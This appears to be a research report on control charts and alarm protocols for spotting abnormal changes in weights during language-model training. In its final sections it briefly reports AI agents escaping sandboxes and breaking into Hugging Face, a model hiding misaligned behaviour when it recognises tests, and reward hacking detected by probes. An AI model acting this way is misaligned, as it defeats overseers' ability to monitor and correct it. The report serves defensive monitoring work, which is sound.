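A team knows its learning rates in advance, so it could calculate how the baseline should move instead of estimating it from the data. It could start from a result in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025). Fan, Liu and colleagues trained small language models with AdamW at constant learning rates until the weight norms stabilized. The singular values of each matrix were then proportional to √(η/d), where η is the learning rate and d is the weight decay, and the shape of the spectrum hardly changed. Halving the learning rate should therefore eventually lower the norm by 29%.

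Because the weights adjust slowly late in a run, a team can't rely on the value the norm would eventually reach. It would have to calculate the norm step by step from the planned learning rates, using an equation like Defazio's, and then set control limits around the result. Neither Defazio nor Fan and colleagues tested such limits.

It is also unclear how much a departure from the expected weight norm would matter. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models with very different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio of learning rate to weight norm (η/‖W‖) at every step. Across 26 comparisons, the average difference in loss had a median of 0.0025 and was always below 0.005. In one of the same setups, changing only the random seed produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016. The models had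 between 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

A chart of the norm alone would have flagged one run of each pair as highly abnormal. The ratio η/‖W‖ is a better candidate because the loss depends on it. But the runs in each pair matched less closely when queries and keys were not normalized, and Liu and colleagues compared the models' losses, not what the models had learned.

No formula of this kind covers a change of data. The usual approach is to treat each phase as a new process and estimate new limits from its own samples. At the batch size of pre-training, the K2-Horizon flagship's mid-training would have lasted about 57,000 steps. A checkpoint every 250 steps would give about 225 samples across four stages, most of them in the first. A team that wanted 100 samples to set the limits in each stage would not have enough, and it would have no working chart while collecting them. The period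 after a switch is a bad time to lack a chart, since the 3.7B model's benchmark scores dropped temporarily during its first mid-training stage.

### Reference runs with other seeds

A second run with the same settings but a different seed goes through every planned change at the same step. The schedule and the data switches affect both runs alike, so there is no need to model them.

A chart needs many such runs to have useful limits. Suppose a statistic is normally distributed across seeds and a team wants the usual false alarm chance of 0.27% for each value. With ten reference runs, the limits have to be 4.3 estimated standard deviations from the mean instead of three, because the mean and the spread are themselves uncertain. With five runs the figure is 7.3, and with three it is 22. A couple of extra runs would be very expensive and still give limits too wide to be useful.

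Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten seeds per model size, which is about the minimum for setting a normal range, and their largest model had only 410 million parameters. They mention another group that trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens each. That group didn't release the checkpoints, so outsiders can't use them to measure how much weight statistics normally vary at that size.

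### Smaller models and loss curves that coincide

Smaller models take less compute to train and can serve as references for a larger one, provided there is a way to translate their curves to the larger model. A simple method does this for the loss.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled both axes of the loss curve. The horizontal axis is the fraction of training completed, and the vertical axis is

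(L(t) − L₀) / (L(T) − L₀)

where L(t) is the loss at step t, T is the last step, and L₀ is an estimate of the loss that no amount of training could improve on. When each model trained for about the most efficient length for its size, curves from different sizes fell on top of each other. Qiu and colleagues call this collapse, a term from physics that has nothing to do with a model failing.

At a constant learning rate, the spread between model sizes was about equal to the spread between seeds of the same size. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves of different sizes differed by less than the raw curves of different seeds, in some cases over the last half of training. The rescaling partly causes this, because dividing every curve by its own final value makes them all end at 1 and cancels out luck that affects a whole run. A live run can't be rescaled this way because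 it has no final value yet. The transformers were also tiny, with 10 to 80 million parameters, and learned to predict image pixels or chess moves.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the method on language models with up to 3.9 billion parameters. They found that the curves matched best with L₀ set to zero, so they simply divided the loss by its final value. The curves coincide under three conditions:

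- The learning-rate schedule has the same shape.
- The number of training tokens per parameter is the same.
- The AdamW timescale, τ = 1/(ηdT), is the same.

The weights take about 1/(ηd) steps to adjust, where η is the learning rate and d is the weight decay. The timescale τ is that number of steps as a fraction of the run. For Open-1B, τ was roughly 0.3. In models with 610 million parameters, changes to the learning rate, weight decay or batch size had the same effect on the curve whenever they changed τ by the same amount.

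The role of tokens per parameter follows from the scaling laws that relate loss to model size and data. At a constant learning rate, and leaving out the part of the loss that training can't reduce, the rescaled curve is

(1 + v⁻ᵃ x⁻ᵃ) / (1 + v⁻ᵃ)

Here x is the fraction of training completed, v is the number of tokens per parameter divided by the most efficient number (about 20), and a is about 0.35. Model size doesn't appear in the formula. At v = 1, or about 20 tokens per parameter, the loss halfway through is 14% above its final value. At 234 tokens per parameter it is only 8% above, because such a run makes more of its progress early.

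### A numerical fault that the residuals exposed

Bergsma and colleagues used these curves to investigate a real fault. They were training a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 424 billion tokens when the smoothed training loss suddenly rose, after 90% of the run. They then compared the larger model's rescaled curve with that of a 500-million-parameter model and found that the two had begun to separate at around 60%, about 127 billion tokens earlier.

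Dating the problem to 60% of the run instead of 90% changed the diagnosis. A problem that began at 90% might have come from repetitive data late in the run, but at 60% the job had restarted on a different allocation of machines. The team trained with different batch sizes, compared each run with the reference, and found a numerical error in the code that computes the loss. The error occurred only when the machines split batches into pieces of certain sizes. The team fixed the code and resumed training from a point before the curves separated, and the new curve followed the reference closely.

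This is the best example in the literature covered here of a smaller model's baseline that worked on a real, unplanned fault. The smaller model also took little compute to train, about 8% of what the larger model needed. At the same number of tokens per parameter, a model a tenth the size needs a hundredth of the compute.

Bergsma and colleagues located the start of the fault in hindsight. They recommend monitoring the residuals live with alarm thresholds, but don't report when an alarm would have gone off or how many false alarms there would have been. The final loss is unknown during training, so they estimate it by choosing the value that best aligns the run's loss curve with the smallest model's between 25% and 50% of the run. The baseline is therefore ready only at the halfway point, and the alignment could hide part of a fault that starts earlier.

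Healthy runs can also leave the common curve. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss fell further below the reference than expected late in training, while their loss on held-out text stayed close to what was expected. A chart with upper and lower limits on training loss could have raised an alarm.

*K2-Horizon* reports a test at production scale, in which four models with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters had nearly identical rescaled loss curves over 22 trillion tokens each. The second condition didn't hold, because the 3.7B model was trained on more than eight times as many tokens per parameter as the 32B model. This may have mattered little because, according to the formula, the curves are flat for most of a run this far above 20 tokens per parameter. *Abra* (2026) reports collapse in image generators too, with differences between sizes no larger than the seed noise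 after the first 15% of training. *Universal scaling law* (2026) proposes a formula for the common curve that takes the schedule into account, which might eventually reduce the need for reference runs.

For weights, Fan and colleagues found that the largest singular value grows with the model's width to the power 0.75 if η/d stays the same. Increasing the width from 512 to 4,096 should therefore multiply that value by 4.8. Not every matrix scales this predictably. In the Pythia models, the norm of the output matrix followed a different path at each size, and in the 1.3-billion-parameter model it grew rapidly only after step 20,000. A few attention layers in each model also developed unusually large singular values, but they were not the same layers at every size.

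### Spectra that settle early

A statistic that drifts less would help. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes dividing each singular value of a matrix by the sum of all of them. The resulting values describe only the shape of the spectrum, so doubling every entry in the matrix leaves them unchanged.

In models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters, this shape came close to its final form early in training, while the weights were still far from their final values. In the smallest model, the change in the shape between measurements peaked at about 0.01 and settled near 0.0001 after the first 1,000 steps. By then the loss had fallen from about 10 to 4, and it improved much more slowly afterward. Conjecture had seen something similar in Pythia, where the spectra of the feed-forward matrices settled into their lasting form by the first checkpoint.

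The shape is therefore better suited to a control chart than the norm, but it still needs limits that change with the learning rate schedule. When Zhang and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth, the variation in the shape immediately dropped sharply. Weight decay increased the variation, which was about a tenth as large with the Muon optimizer as with Adam.

Their measure of closeness, cosine similarity, also makes the spectrum look more settled than it is, because it is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers in descending order. The spectra of a large square matrix of random noise and of a pure rotation differ about as much as the spectra of two ordinary matrices can, yet their cosine similarity is 0.85.

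A gradual change could easily remain below the normal variation. The singular values of the 1,000 by 1,000 noise matrix from earlier add up to about 268. A new direction of strength 1 raises the largest singular value from 0.632 to 1.1, which changes its share of the total by 0.0017. If that change is spread evenly over 100 measurements, the share changes by 0.000017 from one measurement to the next, compared with a normal variation of 0.0001. These small changes would add up if each spectrum were compared with a fixed earlier one instead of the previous one.

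The models kept learning long after their spectra had settled, so most of that later learning must have changed the matrices' singular vectors rather than the relative sizes of their singular values. The statistic is steady partly because much of what training does has little effect on it. An alarm from it would be stronger evidence of an unexpected change than an alarm from the norm, but the absence of an alarm would be very weak evidence that the run was normal.

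### A run with nothing to compare it to

A frontier run is usually the only one of its kind, sometimes even within a model family. Four of the six K2-Horizon models had matching loss curves, but the flagship wasn't one of them. It has ten times as many parameters as the next largest model, it was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens instead of 22 trillion, and its training data changed partway through. If its curve had departed from the others', nobody could have known whether that was a fault or the normal effect of those differences.

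Layers in the same run can serve as references for one another. In Defazio's theory, every layer followed by normalization approaches the same ratio of gradient norm to weight norm, and the layers of an image classifier did so in practice. Engineers could chart each layer's ratio relative to the median of all layers. A change in the learning rate would affect every layer in roughly the same way, so it would largely cancel out, and some of the effect of new data might cancel out too. The chart could detect a fault in a single layer without a second run for comparison, but it could not detect a change that affected all layers equally.

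## How many false alarms would there be?

Even a chart with a perfect baseline raises false alarms, and a large model needs many charts. A hypothetical model might have 60 layers with seven large weight matrices in each, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part. Charting three statistics per matrix, such as the norm, the largest singular value and the stable rank, would require 1,260 charts. If the run lasts 450,000 steps, like the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training, and the software samples every statistic every 250 steps, each chart has 1,800 samples. Across all the charts, that makes about 2.27 million comparisons with a limit.

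We assume for now that the engineers know each statistic's true mean and standard deviation, and that the values are normally distributed and independent of one another. With three-sigma limits, the run would have about 6,100 false alarms, an average of more than three at each sampling time. Wider limits sharply reduce the number of false alarms but delay detection. The last two columns show the average time to detect a lasting shift of three standard deviations in one chart.

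| Limits, in standard deviations | False alarms per run | Samples to detect the shift | Steps to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,100 | 2 | 500 |
| 4.45 | 20 | 14 | 3,400 |
| 5.05 | 1 | 50 | 12,400 |
| 5.59 | 0.05 | 208 | 52,000 |

With an average of one false alarm per run, the chance of at least one is still 63%. Reducing that chance to about 5% requires the limits in the last row.

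A CUSUM works much better with so many comparisons. By a standard approximation, raising its threshold from 5 to about 13.5 limits false alarms to one per run across all 1,260 charts. It would then detect the three-sigma shift in about six samples and a one-sigma shift in about 27. A Shewhart chart with limits at 5.05 sigma would need 39,000 samples on average to detect a one-sigma shift, but the run has only 1,800.

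With limits this wide, the false alarm rate depends heavily on the exact shape of the distribution. A t distribution with ten degrees of freedom looks much like a normal one but has heavier tails. With the same standard deviation, it has 2.7 times as many values outside three-sigma limits and about 480 times as many outside 5.05-sigma limits. If the statistics followed this distribution, the run would have about 480 false alarms instead of one.

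Similar errors occur in practice. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) tested a textbook threshold for finding hidden computing jobs in electricity measurements. The threshold was designed for background noise that stayed the same every hour, and it gave 100 to 1,000 times as many false alarms as intended. The researchers replaced it with thresholds learned from each meter's readings in earlier hours.

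### Samples that resemble their neighbours

Weights change little in 250 steps, so successive samples are correlated. Engineers often estimate σ from the differences between successive samples, as in the school bus example, but correlated samples differ less than independent ones, so the estimate is too low. If the correlation is 0.9, the estimate is σ√(1 − 0.9), or 0.32σ. Limits meant to be at three standard deviations are then at only 0.95, and about a third of all normal points fall outside them, or roughly 780,000 points in the hypothetical run.

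The simplest remedy is to widen the limits. To put them at 5.05 true standard deviations, we would have to set them at 16 estimated standard deviations. This restores the intended share of points outside the limits, although the false alarms come in clusters. It doesn't fix a CUSUM, which adds up successive deviations on the same side, so a slow, harmless wander triggers the same alarm as a lasting shift.

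Alwan and Roberts proposed another remedy in 1988. They fit a time-series model to the data and chart its forecast errors. In the simplest model, the forecast for the next sample is

μ + 0.9 (xₜ₋₁ − μ)

and if the model is right, the errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.44σ. Wardell, in *Statistical process control of correlated discrete manufacturing processes*, worked out how long such a chart takes to detect a shift in the mean.

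The result depends on how suddenly the shift arrives. If the statistic jumps by 3σ between two samples, the first forecast error is off by the full 3σ, or 6.9 error standard deviations. Limits at 5.05 error standard deviations catch this 97% of the time. But the next forecast starts from the shifted value, so later errors are off by only 0.3σ, or 0.7 error standard deviations. If the chart misses the shift at the first sample, its chance of detecting it at each later one is about one in 150,000. If the same shift develops over ten samples, the errors are never off by more than 1.3 error standard deviations, and the chart will almost certainly miss it. The plain version of this chart is therefore poorly suited to detecting a reorganization that takes a few thousand steps. A CUSUM of the errors would detect the small persistent error, but only after roughly 60 samples, or 15,000 steps.

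Alwan and Roberts also plotted the model's fitted values, without limits, to show where the process was heading. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* examines putting limits on that second chart too. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* (1995) describes a moving centre line based on an EWMA, which avoids fitting a full model. It also reports that extra tests on the forecast errors help detect shifts. The SAS manual describes "considerable disagreement" about how to handle correlated measurements, and some engineers would rather adjust the process continuously than chart it.

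Sampling less often also reduces the correlation, to about 0.1 at one sample per 5,500 steps. It also means fewer comparisons, so the limits can be narrowed to 4.42. But detecting the three-sigma shift then takes 13 samples, or 71,000 steps.

### Combining the charts

The T² statistic, which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1931, replaces many charts with one:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current values, μ the list of their means and Σ their covariance matrix. If the statistics are independent, T² is the sum of the squared deviations in standard units. If they are correlated, it also detects unusual combinations of values. For example, if two statistics have a correlation of 0.9 and both are one standard deviation high, T² is 1.05. If one is one standard deviation high and the other is one standard deviation low, T² is 20, well above the usual limit of 11.8, although neither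 value is unusual by itself.

With 1,260 independent statistics, T² averages 1,260 with a standard deviation of 50. A limit of about 1,430 gives one false alarm per run. A three-sigma shift in a single statistic adds only 9 to T², so the chart would take around 900 samples, or half the run, to detect it. But if every statistic shifts by half a standard deviation, T² rises by 315, and the chart has a 99% chance of raising an alarm at the first sample. Separate charts with limits at 5.05 standard deviations would take about 300 samples to detect the same change. T² is therefore better for detecting a change that affects the whole network, but separate charts are better for a fault in one matrix.

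The multivariate EWMA smooths each statistic before computing T², which helps detect small, persistent shifts. Both methods need the covariance matrix, and inverting an estimate of it requires more samples than there are statistics. The hypothetical run would not have that many samples until after step 315,000. Charting each layer's 21 statistics together would require far fewer samples.

Another approach keeps the charts separate but lets the limits depend on how many of them look unusual at once. Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 procedure for controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false, works as follows:

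1. For each of m charts, compute a p-value, the chance of a deviation at least this large when nothing has changed.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most i · q / m, where q is the tolerated false discovery rate.
4. Flag the charts with the i smallest p-values.

The usual q of 10% is too high here. When nothing has changed, every flag is false, and independent charts have a 10% chance of producing at least one at each sampling time. Over the run's 1,800 sampling times, 180 would have false alarms. Reducing this to one requires a q of 1/1,800, at which a chart that deviates alone must still cross the earlier limit of 5.05. If 100 charts deviate together, the limit falls to 4.1, so the procedure speeds up the detection of broad changes but not of isolated ones.

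### Tests without a normal distribution

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, control the average run length without assuming normal or independent data. Their method resembles betting. At every sample, the software starts a new bet of 1 unit that the statistic has shifted, and keeps all earlier bets going. As long as nothing has changed, no bet is expected to gain. After n samples the n bets are together worth at most n on average. If M is their total value and τ the time of the alarm, then

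E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

If the alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, the left side is at least 1/α, so the average run length E[τ] is too.

Shin and colleagues illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They defined "no change" as losing by at least one point on average, and assumed only that no game's margin would exceed 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the method raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

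An average of such detectors is also a valid detector, even if they depend on one another. A team could average all 1,260 and raise an alarm when the average reaches 1,800. If only one detector responded to a change, it would have to reach 2.27 million to trigger the alarm, but its value would grow exponentially, so this would take only about twice as long as reaching 1,800. Engineers would still have to define "no change", usually as a bound on the expected value given everything observed so far. A strongly correlated series crosses such a bound whenever it wanders, so they would need to apply the method to the errors of a forecast instead of to the series itself.

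Conformal test martingales don't even require a bound on the mean. They rank each new value among all earlier ones. If the order of the values is random, every rank is equally likely, so the software places bets that win when some ranks occur more often than others. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) recommends the approach because the CUSUM relies on strong assumptions about the data before and after the change.

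Early versions could be very slow to detect a change. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that their delay can grow with the square root of the average run length, which is about 1,500 for a run length of 2.27 million samples. In the paper's new version, the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, divided by a measure of how much the distribution has changed. For a one-sigma shift in normal data, this is about 29 samples, close to the CUSUM's 27, so in the long run the method loses very little speed by not assuming a normal distribution.

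A long average run length doesn't rule out an early false alarm. By Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's bound, the chance of one within the first m samples is at most m divided by the guaranteed average run length. Ensuring a chance of at most 5% over 1,800 samples therefore requires a guaranteed average run length of 36,000 samples.

Their method assumes independent samples, which makes it hard to apply to weight statistics. While Open-1B's query and key norms were growing, nearly every new value was the highest so far. A rank-based test would quickly have raised an alarm. The alarm would have been correct, because the order of the values was not random, but the cause was ordinary training.

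### How many alarms would be real?

How useful an alarm is also depends on how often real changes happen. Suppose the hypothetical run has three real changes, the charts detect 80% of them, and there are 20 false alarms. On average, 2.4 of the 22.4 alarms are real, or about one in nine. With three-sigma limits, one alarm in 2,500 would be real. With a single false alarm per run, about 70% of alarms would be real, if the charts still detected 80% of the changes in time.

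The assumption of three real changes per run may be far too high. If only one run in ten has a real change, then even with just one false alarm per run, only about one alarm in fourteen is real. Better detection would raise that share only slightly, because the charts already find most of the real changes, so a large increase would require fewer false alarms.

Ecologists and climate scientists have debated this problem for years, because they also look for warnings of rare collapses. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), a study of honey bee colonies, uses Bayes' theorem to separate the chance of a signal before a collapse from the chance of a collapse after a signal. Beekeepers need to know the second, which depends on how common collapse is and how often surviving colonies show the same signal.

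### Selecting cases that are known to have collapsed

Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) cites a 1968 California case in which the prosecution argued that fewer than one person in 12 million would match a witness's description. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so the figure doesn't give the chance that the defendant was innocent.

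They showed that the same mistake can make early warnings look better than they are. They simulated 1,000 animal populations, each of which would die out if its numbers fell below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so there was no loss of stability to warn of, but 266 of the populations died out by chance. Just before they collapsed, these populations were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation, the usual signs of critical slowing down.

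This is because a population with a strong pull back to its normal size can cross the threshold only through a quick run of losses, which looks autocorrelated and has a high variance. A researcher who studied only the 266 collapses would conclude that the warnings worked. Cutting off the last part of each series would remove the bias, but nobody knows exactly where to cut. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) extends the argument to any large chance deviation, even one that doesn't end in a collapse.

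Some of the evidence on training runs has this weakness. Hennick and Corlouer tested their spectral heat capacity mostly on transitions they already knew about, and Kataria studied the falling weight norm only in networks that went on to generalize. Loss spikes can be partly due to chance too, so signals found by looking back from a spike are suspect. The K2 Team was unsure whether the rise in the gradient norm in the last ten steps was already part of the spike, which is the same problem of deciding where to separate the spike from the steps before it.

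Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicating experiments and keeping every run, not just those that collapsed. Van der Wal and colleagues did this with their 50 Pythia runs. The K2 Team's analysis of the gradient norm also avoids most of the selection bias, because the team estimated the odds of a spike using ordinary steps as well as steps that preceded spikes. Xu's grokking study included controls, and the supposed signal appeared in one of the six controls with matching weight decay.

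### False alarms in healthy training runs

The test closest to a control chart on spectral statistics is in Wang (2026), *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*. Wang post-trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, using three seeds. After 300 healthy steps, each run split into a healthy branch and three damaged ones. One damaged branch used too high a learning rate, one repeated the same eight examples, and one used a different kind of data at a high learning rate. Every ten steps, CUSUMs checked five statistics of the model's representations for both rises and falls. Wang set the alarm limits using the healthy branches of two seeds and tested them on the third, repeating this until each seed had been used for testing.

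The charts detected all nine damaged branches within 60 steps. They also raised a false alarm in each of the three healthy branches, at steps 60, 450 and 460, even though the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations. Healthy seeds differed from one another by more than the noise within each run. Charting each statistic's change since the split, instead of its level, removed only one of the three false alarms.

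A three-sigma limit on the held-out loss gave no false alarms. The charts beat it in only one of the nine cases, by a single measurement, but they helped identify the kind of damage. Repeating the same eight examples raised the held-out loss by 75% relative to healthy training, but the effective rank of the representations nearly doubled instead of falling, so a chart with only a lower limit would have missed the change.

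Wang also warns against setting limits and counting false alarms on the same runs. In a simulation with 12 independent charts, Wang chose thresholds that gave no false alarms on two calibration series. On new data, at least one of the 12 charts raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

Karlov and Kravatskiy counted false alarms on an actual weight statistic, the weight norm of a small image classifier. They froze layers, pruned weights or cut the learning rate at a known step, then compared two alarm methods. One checks the latest windows of the series against the windows just before them, and the other is a CUSUM with a baseline fixed at the start.

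| Statistic of the weight norm | Latest against preceding windows | CUSUM with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average change between samples | 27 of 28 detected, 0 of 16 false alarms | 27 of 28 detected, 12 of 16 false alarms |
| Same, divided by the window's standard deviation | 28 of 28 detected, 0 of 16 false alarms | 28 of 28 detected, 4 of 16 false alarms |
| Average level | 4 of 28 detected, 0 of 16 false alarms | 0 of 28 detected, 0 of 16 false alarms |

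The CUSUM probably did worse because its baseline stayed fixed as training progressed. The 16 comparison series are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, since half were rescaled or smoothed copies of logs from unchanged runs. When Karlov and Kravatskiy varied the time of the intervention, their own, more elaborate statistic went from no false alarms to alarms in five of ten unchanged runs. The average change between samples still had no false alarms, and it detected all 30 interventions. That is the best result so far for a simple weight statistic, but freezing or pruning layers is a drastic change, and no false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true rate as high as one in four.

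Xia and colleagues report the false alarm rate per training step for the part of their system that monitors activations for hardware errors. They first set each limit at the highest score observed in 100 fault-free steps. On 200 new steps, those limits gave false alarms on 16.5% of steps in one model and 8.5% in the other. Multiplying the limits by 2.5 removed all the false alarms, but in the first model it also reduced the share of the smallest faults caught from 100% to 35%. In a longer test, the monitor raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps. At that rate, a run of 450,000 steps would have about 280, though with only one observed alarm the true figure could be from 7 to 1,500. These false alarms are tolerable because each one leads only to a repeated step.

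Altenbernd et al. and Jiang et al. also counted false alarms from their monitors of hardware errors and software bugs. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) reports one false alarm from its checks for silent faults, caused by a rule based on the incorrect assumption that one layer was stored in low precision.

No one has measured a false alarm rate for most of the other proposals. Huang and colleagues compared faulty runs with a healthy one but set no alarm limit, and Bergsma and colleagues found their numerical fault in hindsight. Xu applied a CUSUM to weight updates without counting false alarms. *K2-Horizon* and *K2-V2* define a spike by the same z-score that flags it, so no flag can be false. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) suggests an alarm when the largest squared key vector in an attention head is more than five times the average. About 12 of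 the 5,888 heads in the 16 finished models it examined exceed that limit. The paper leaves testing on live runs to future work.

The public Pythia checkpoints could provide a better estimate. The 48 runs that trained normally have 154 checkpoints each, or about 7,400 samples per statistic. Researchers could set limits on some seeds and count alarms on the rest. But even if all the samples were independent and a chart raised no false alarms on them, that would only show that its false alarm rate is probably below one in 2,500, while the hypothetical run needs a rate of one in 2.27 million.

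## What should happen after an alarm?

Some false alarms are unavoidable, so a team has to decide before the run how thoroughly to investigate each alarm. Factories use an out-of-control action plan for this. 6sigma.us' *Out of Control Action Plan (OCAP)*, a training company's guide, defines it as a set of steps to identify, contain and correct the problem when a process goes beyond its control limits. SPC for Excel's *Control Strategies* recommends a plan for every chart in use. Each plan describes the alarm, its possible causes, how to check each cause and what the check found. The people closest to the process write the plan, and over time it becomes a permanent record of what went wrong.

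For high-precision measurements, NIST's *Remedial actions* recommends four steps:

1. Repeat the measurement to find out whether the signal was an accident or a lasting change.
2. Replace the affected results with new ones.
3. Look for gradual drift in the recent data.
4. If nobody can bring the process back under control, compute new limits from recent data.

The fourth step is risky in a training run because new limits would make a lasting internal reorganization part of the normal range, even if nobody understood it.

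A plan for responding to alarms during a training run also needs to name a person responsible and a deadline, because training normally continues while people investigate. If the hypothetical run of 450,000 steps takes 60 days, it will complete another 52,500 steps during a week's delay.

### How many alarms people can handle

Chemical plants have learned to limit the number of alarms as well. According to ABB, a maker of control systems, two documents changed how engineers design alarms: EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999, and the standard ISA-18.2 from 2009. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of the guide. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines their targets:

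| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any 10 minutes | 10 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms by priority | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five per ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes is based on the time an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the effect. If alarms come faster than that in normal operation, operators stop trusting them and get into the habit of ignoring them.

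With three-sigma limits, the hypothetical run had 6,100 false alarms over 60 days, or about four an hour. That rate is within the target for a chemical plant, but nobody can investigate a weight matrix in ten minutes. If each alarm took an engineer a full day, the team would need about 100 engineers just to investigate the false ones. If the run had only 20 false alarms, one engineer would spend 20 of the 60 days on them.

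Average alarm rates also don't show floods of alarms. A planned cut in the learning rate could push hundreds of charts over their limits at once, so the software should group alarms that start together and report them as one. Plant operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which suppresses it for a limited time. A training team could shelve alarms around a planned change, as long as the suppression ends automatically.

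### A proposed protocol for training runs

OpenAI already uses a graded response when it monitors the behaviour of its AI agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes of the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

The following proposed protocol applies the same idea to weight alarms. Nobody has tested it on a large run. The costs are rough estimates for a 60-day run the size of the K2-Horizon flagship's pre-training (375 billion parameters and about 33 million tokens per step).

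| Step | What it can tell apart | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the current checkpoint and the last one from before the change | Nothing yet, but the later steps need both | 4.5 terabytes each |
| 2. Check the logs, the schedule, the data and the machines | Real changes, planned changes and measurement errors | A few hours of an engineer's time |
| 3. Replay 500 steps twice | Hardware faults, unusual data and causes already in the checkpoint | 0.2% of the run |
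| 4. Compare neighbouring layers and reference runs | Local faults and changes across the network | Almost nothing if the software already logs the statistics |
| 5. Run capability and behaviour tests | Harmless changes in the weights and changes in what the model does | A few training steps' worth of compute, more for long answers |
| 6. Continue, roll back or pause | | Nothing, 0.4% of the run for 2,000 steps, or 1.7% per day |

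Saving a checkpoint has to come first because teams delete most checkpoints. It should include the optimizer's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator, or nobody can replay the steps. An incident in July 2026 illustrates the problem. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards but could not query the main model involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that OpenAI told METR its own researchers couldn't query it either.

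In the second step, engineers recompute the statistic from the saved file. If the result differs from the logged value, the problem is in the logging. They also look for planned changes at that point in the run and check that copies of the same weights on different machines still match.

The first replay uses the same batches on different machines. If the change disappears, a silent hardware error is a likely cause, though tiny rounding differences can also make a replay diverge from the original run. The second replay uses different batches. If the change appears only with the original batches, the data probably caused it. If it appears in both replays, the cause was already in the checkpoint, or training would have produced the change anyway.

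A replay has to start before the change, which may be long before the alarm. A CUSUM set for one false alarm per run takes about 27 samples, or 6,750 training steps, to detect a shift of one standard deviation. Engineers can estimate when the change began from the last sample at which the sum was zero. Replaying 6,750 training steps twice would take 3% of the run's computation, so a team might do steps 4 and 5 first. If the team suspects faulty hardware, the replay is more urgent, because every further training step on a faulty machine could add to the damage.

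Capability tests miss small changes. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, the difference between two checkpoints' scores has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points from chance alone. A three-point drop is therefore weak evidence of a real change. Even a large drop can be temporary, as it was in the 3.7B K2-Horizon model, so the team should also test a later checkpoint before rolling back.

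If the tests show no change, the run can continue and the team keeps the saved files. If the team finds a cause, such as a faulty machine or a corrupt batch, it removes the cause and rolls the run back to before the change. Pausing makes most sense when the model's behaviour has got worse and nobody knows why.

### A second look inside the model

Behaviour tests are less informative if the model recognizes them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become much better at noticing that it was in a test. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from the model's internal activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A checkpoint could likewise pass the tests in step 5 because it recognizes them.

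Interpretability tools might reveal such cases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. An engineer could run the same prompts through checkpoints from before and after an alarm and compare the descriptions. Repeating the comparison with two checkpoints from an uneventful stretch of training would show how much the descriptions normally differ.

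*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and that they depend on which layer the tool reads. The tool may also be less accurate just after an alarm if the network has changed since the tool learned to describe it. The descriptions are therefore better for suggesting what to test next than for closing an investigation.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic sees a more urgent need for monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People may therefore learn less from reading what it writes.

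Some tools look for one known behaviour. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect when a model obtains a high score without really doing the task. If the replays point to the data, another tool might help find the examples responsible. Ai2, which develops open models, reports that Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in one of them back to individual examples from preference training. But an engineer needs to know which behaviour to trace, and a weight alarm doesn't identify it.

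### What current rules tie to training

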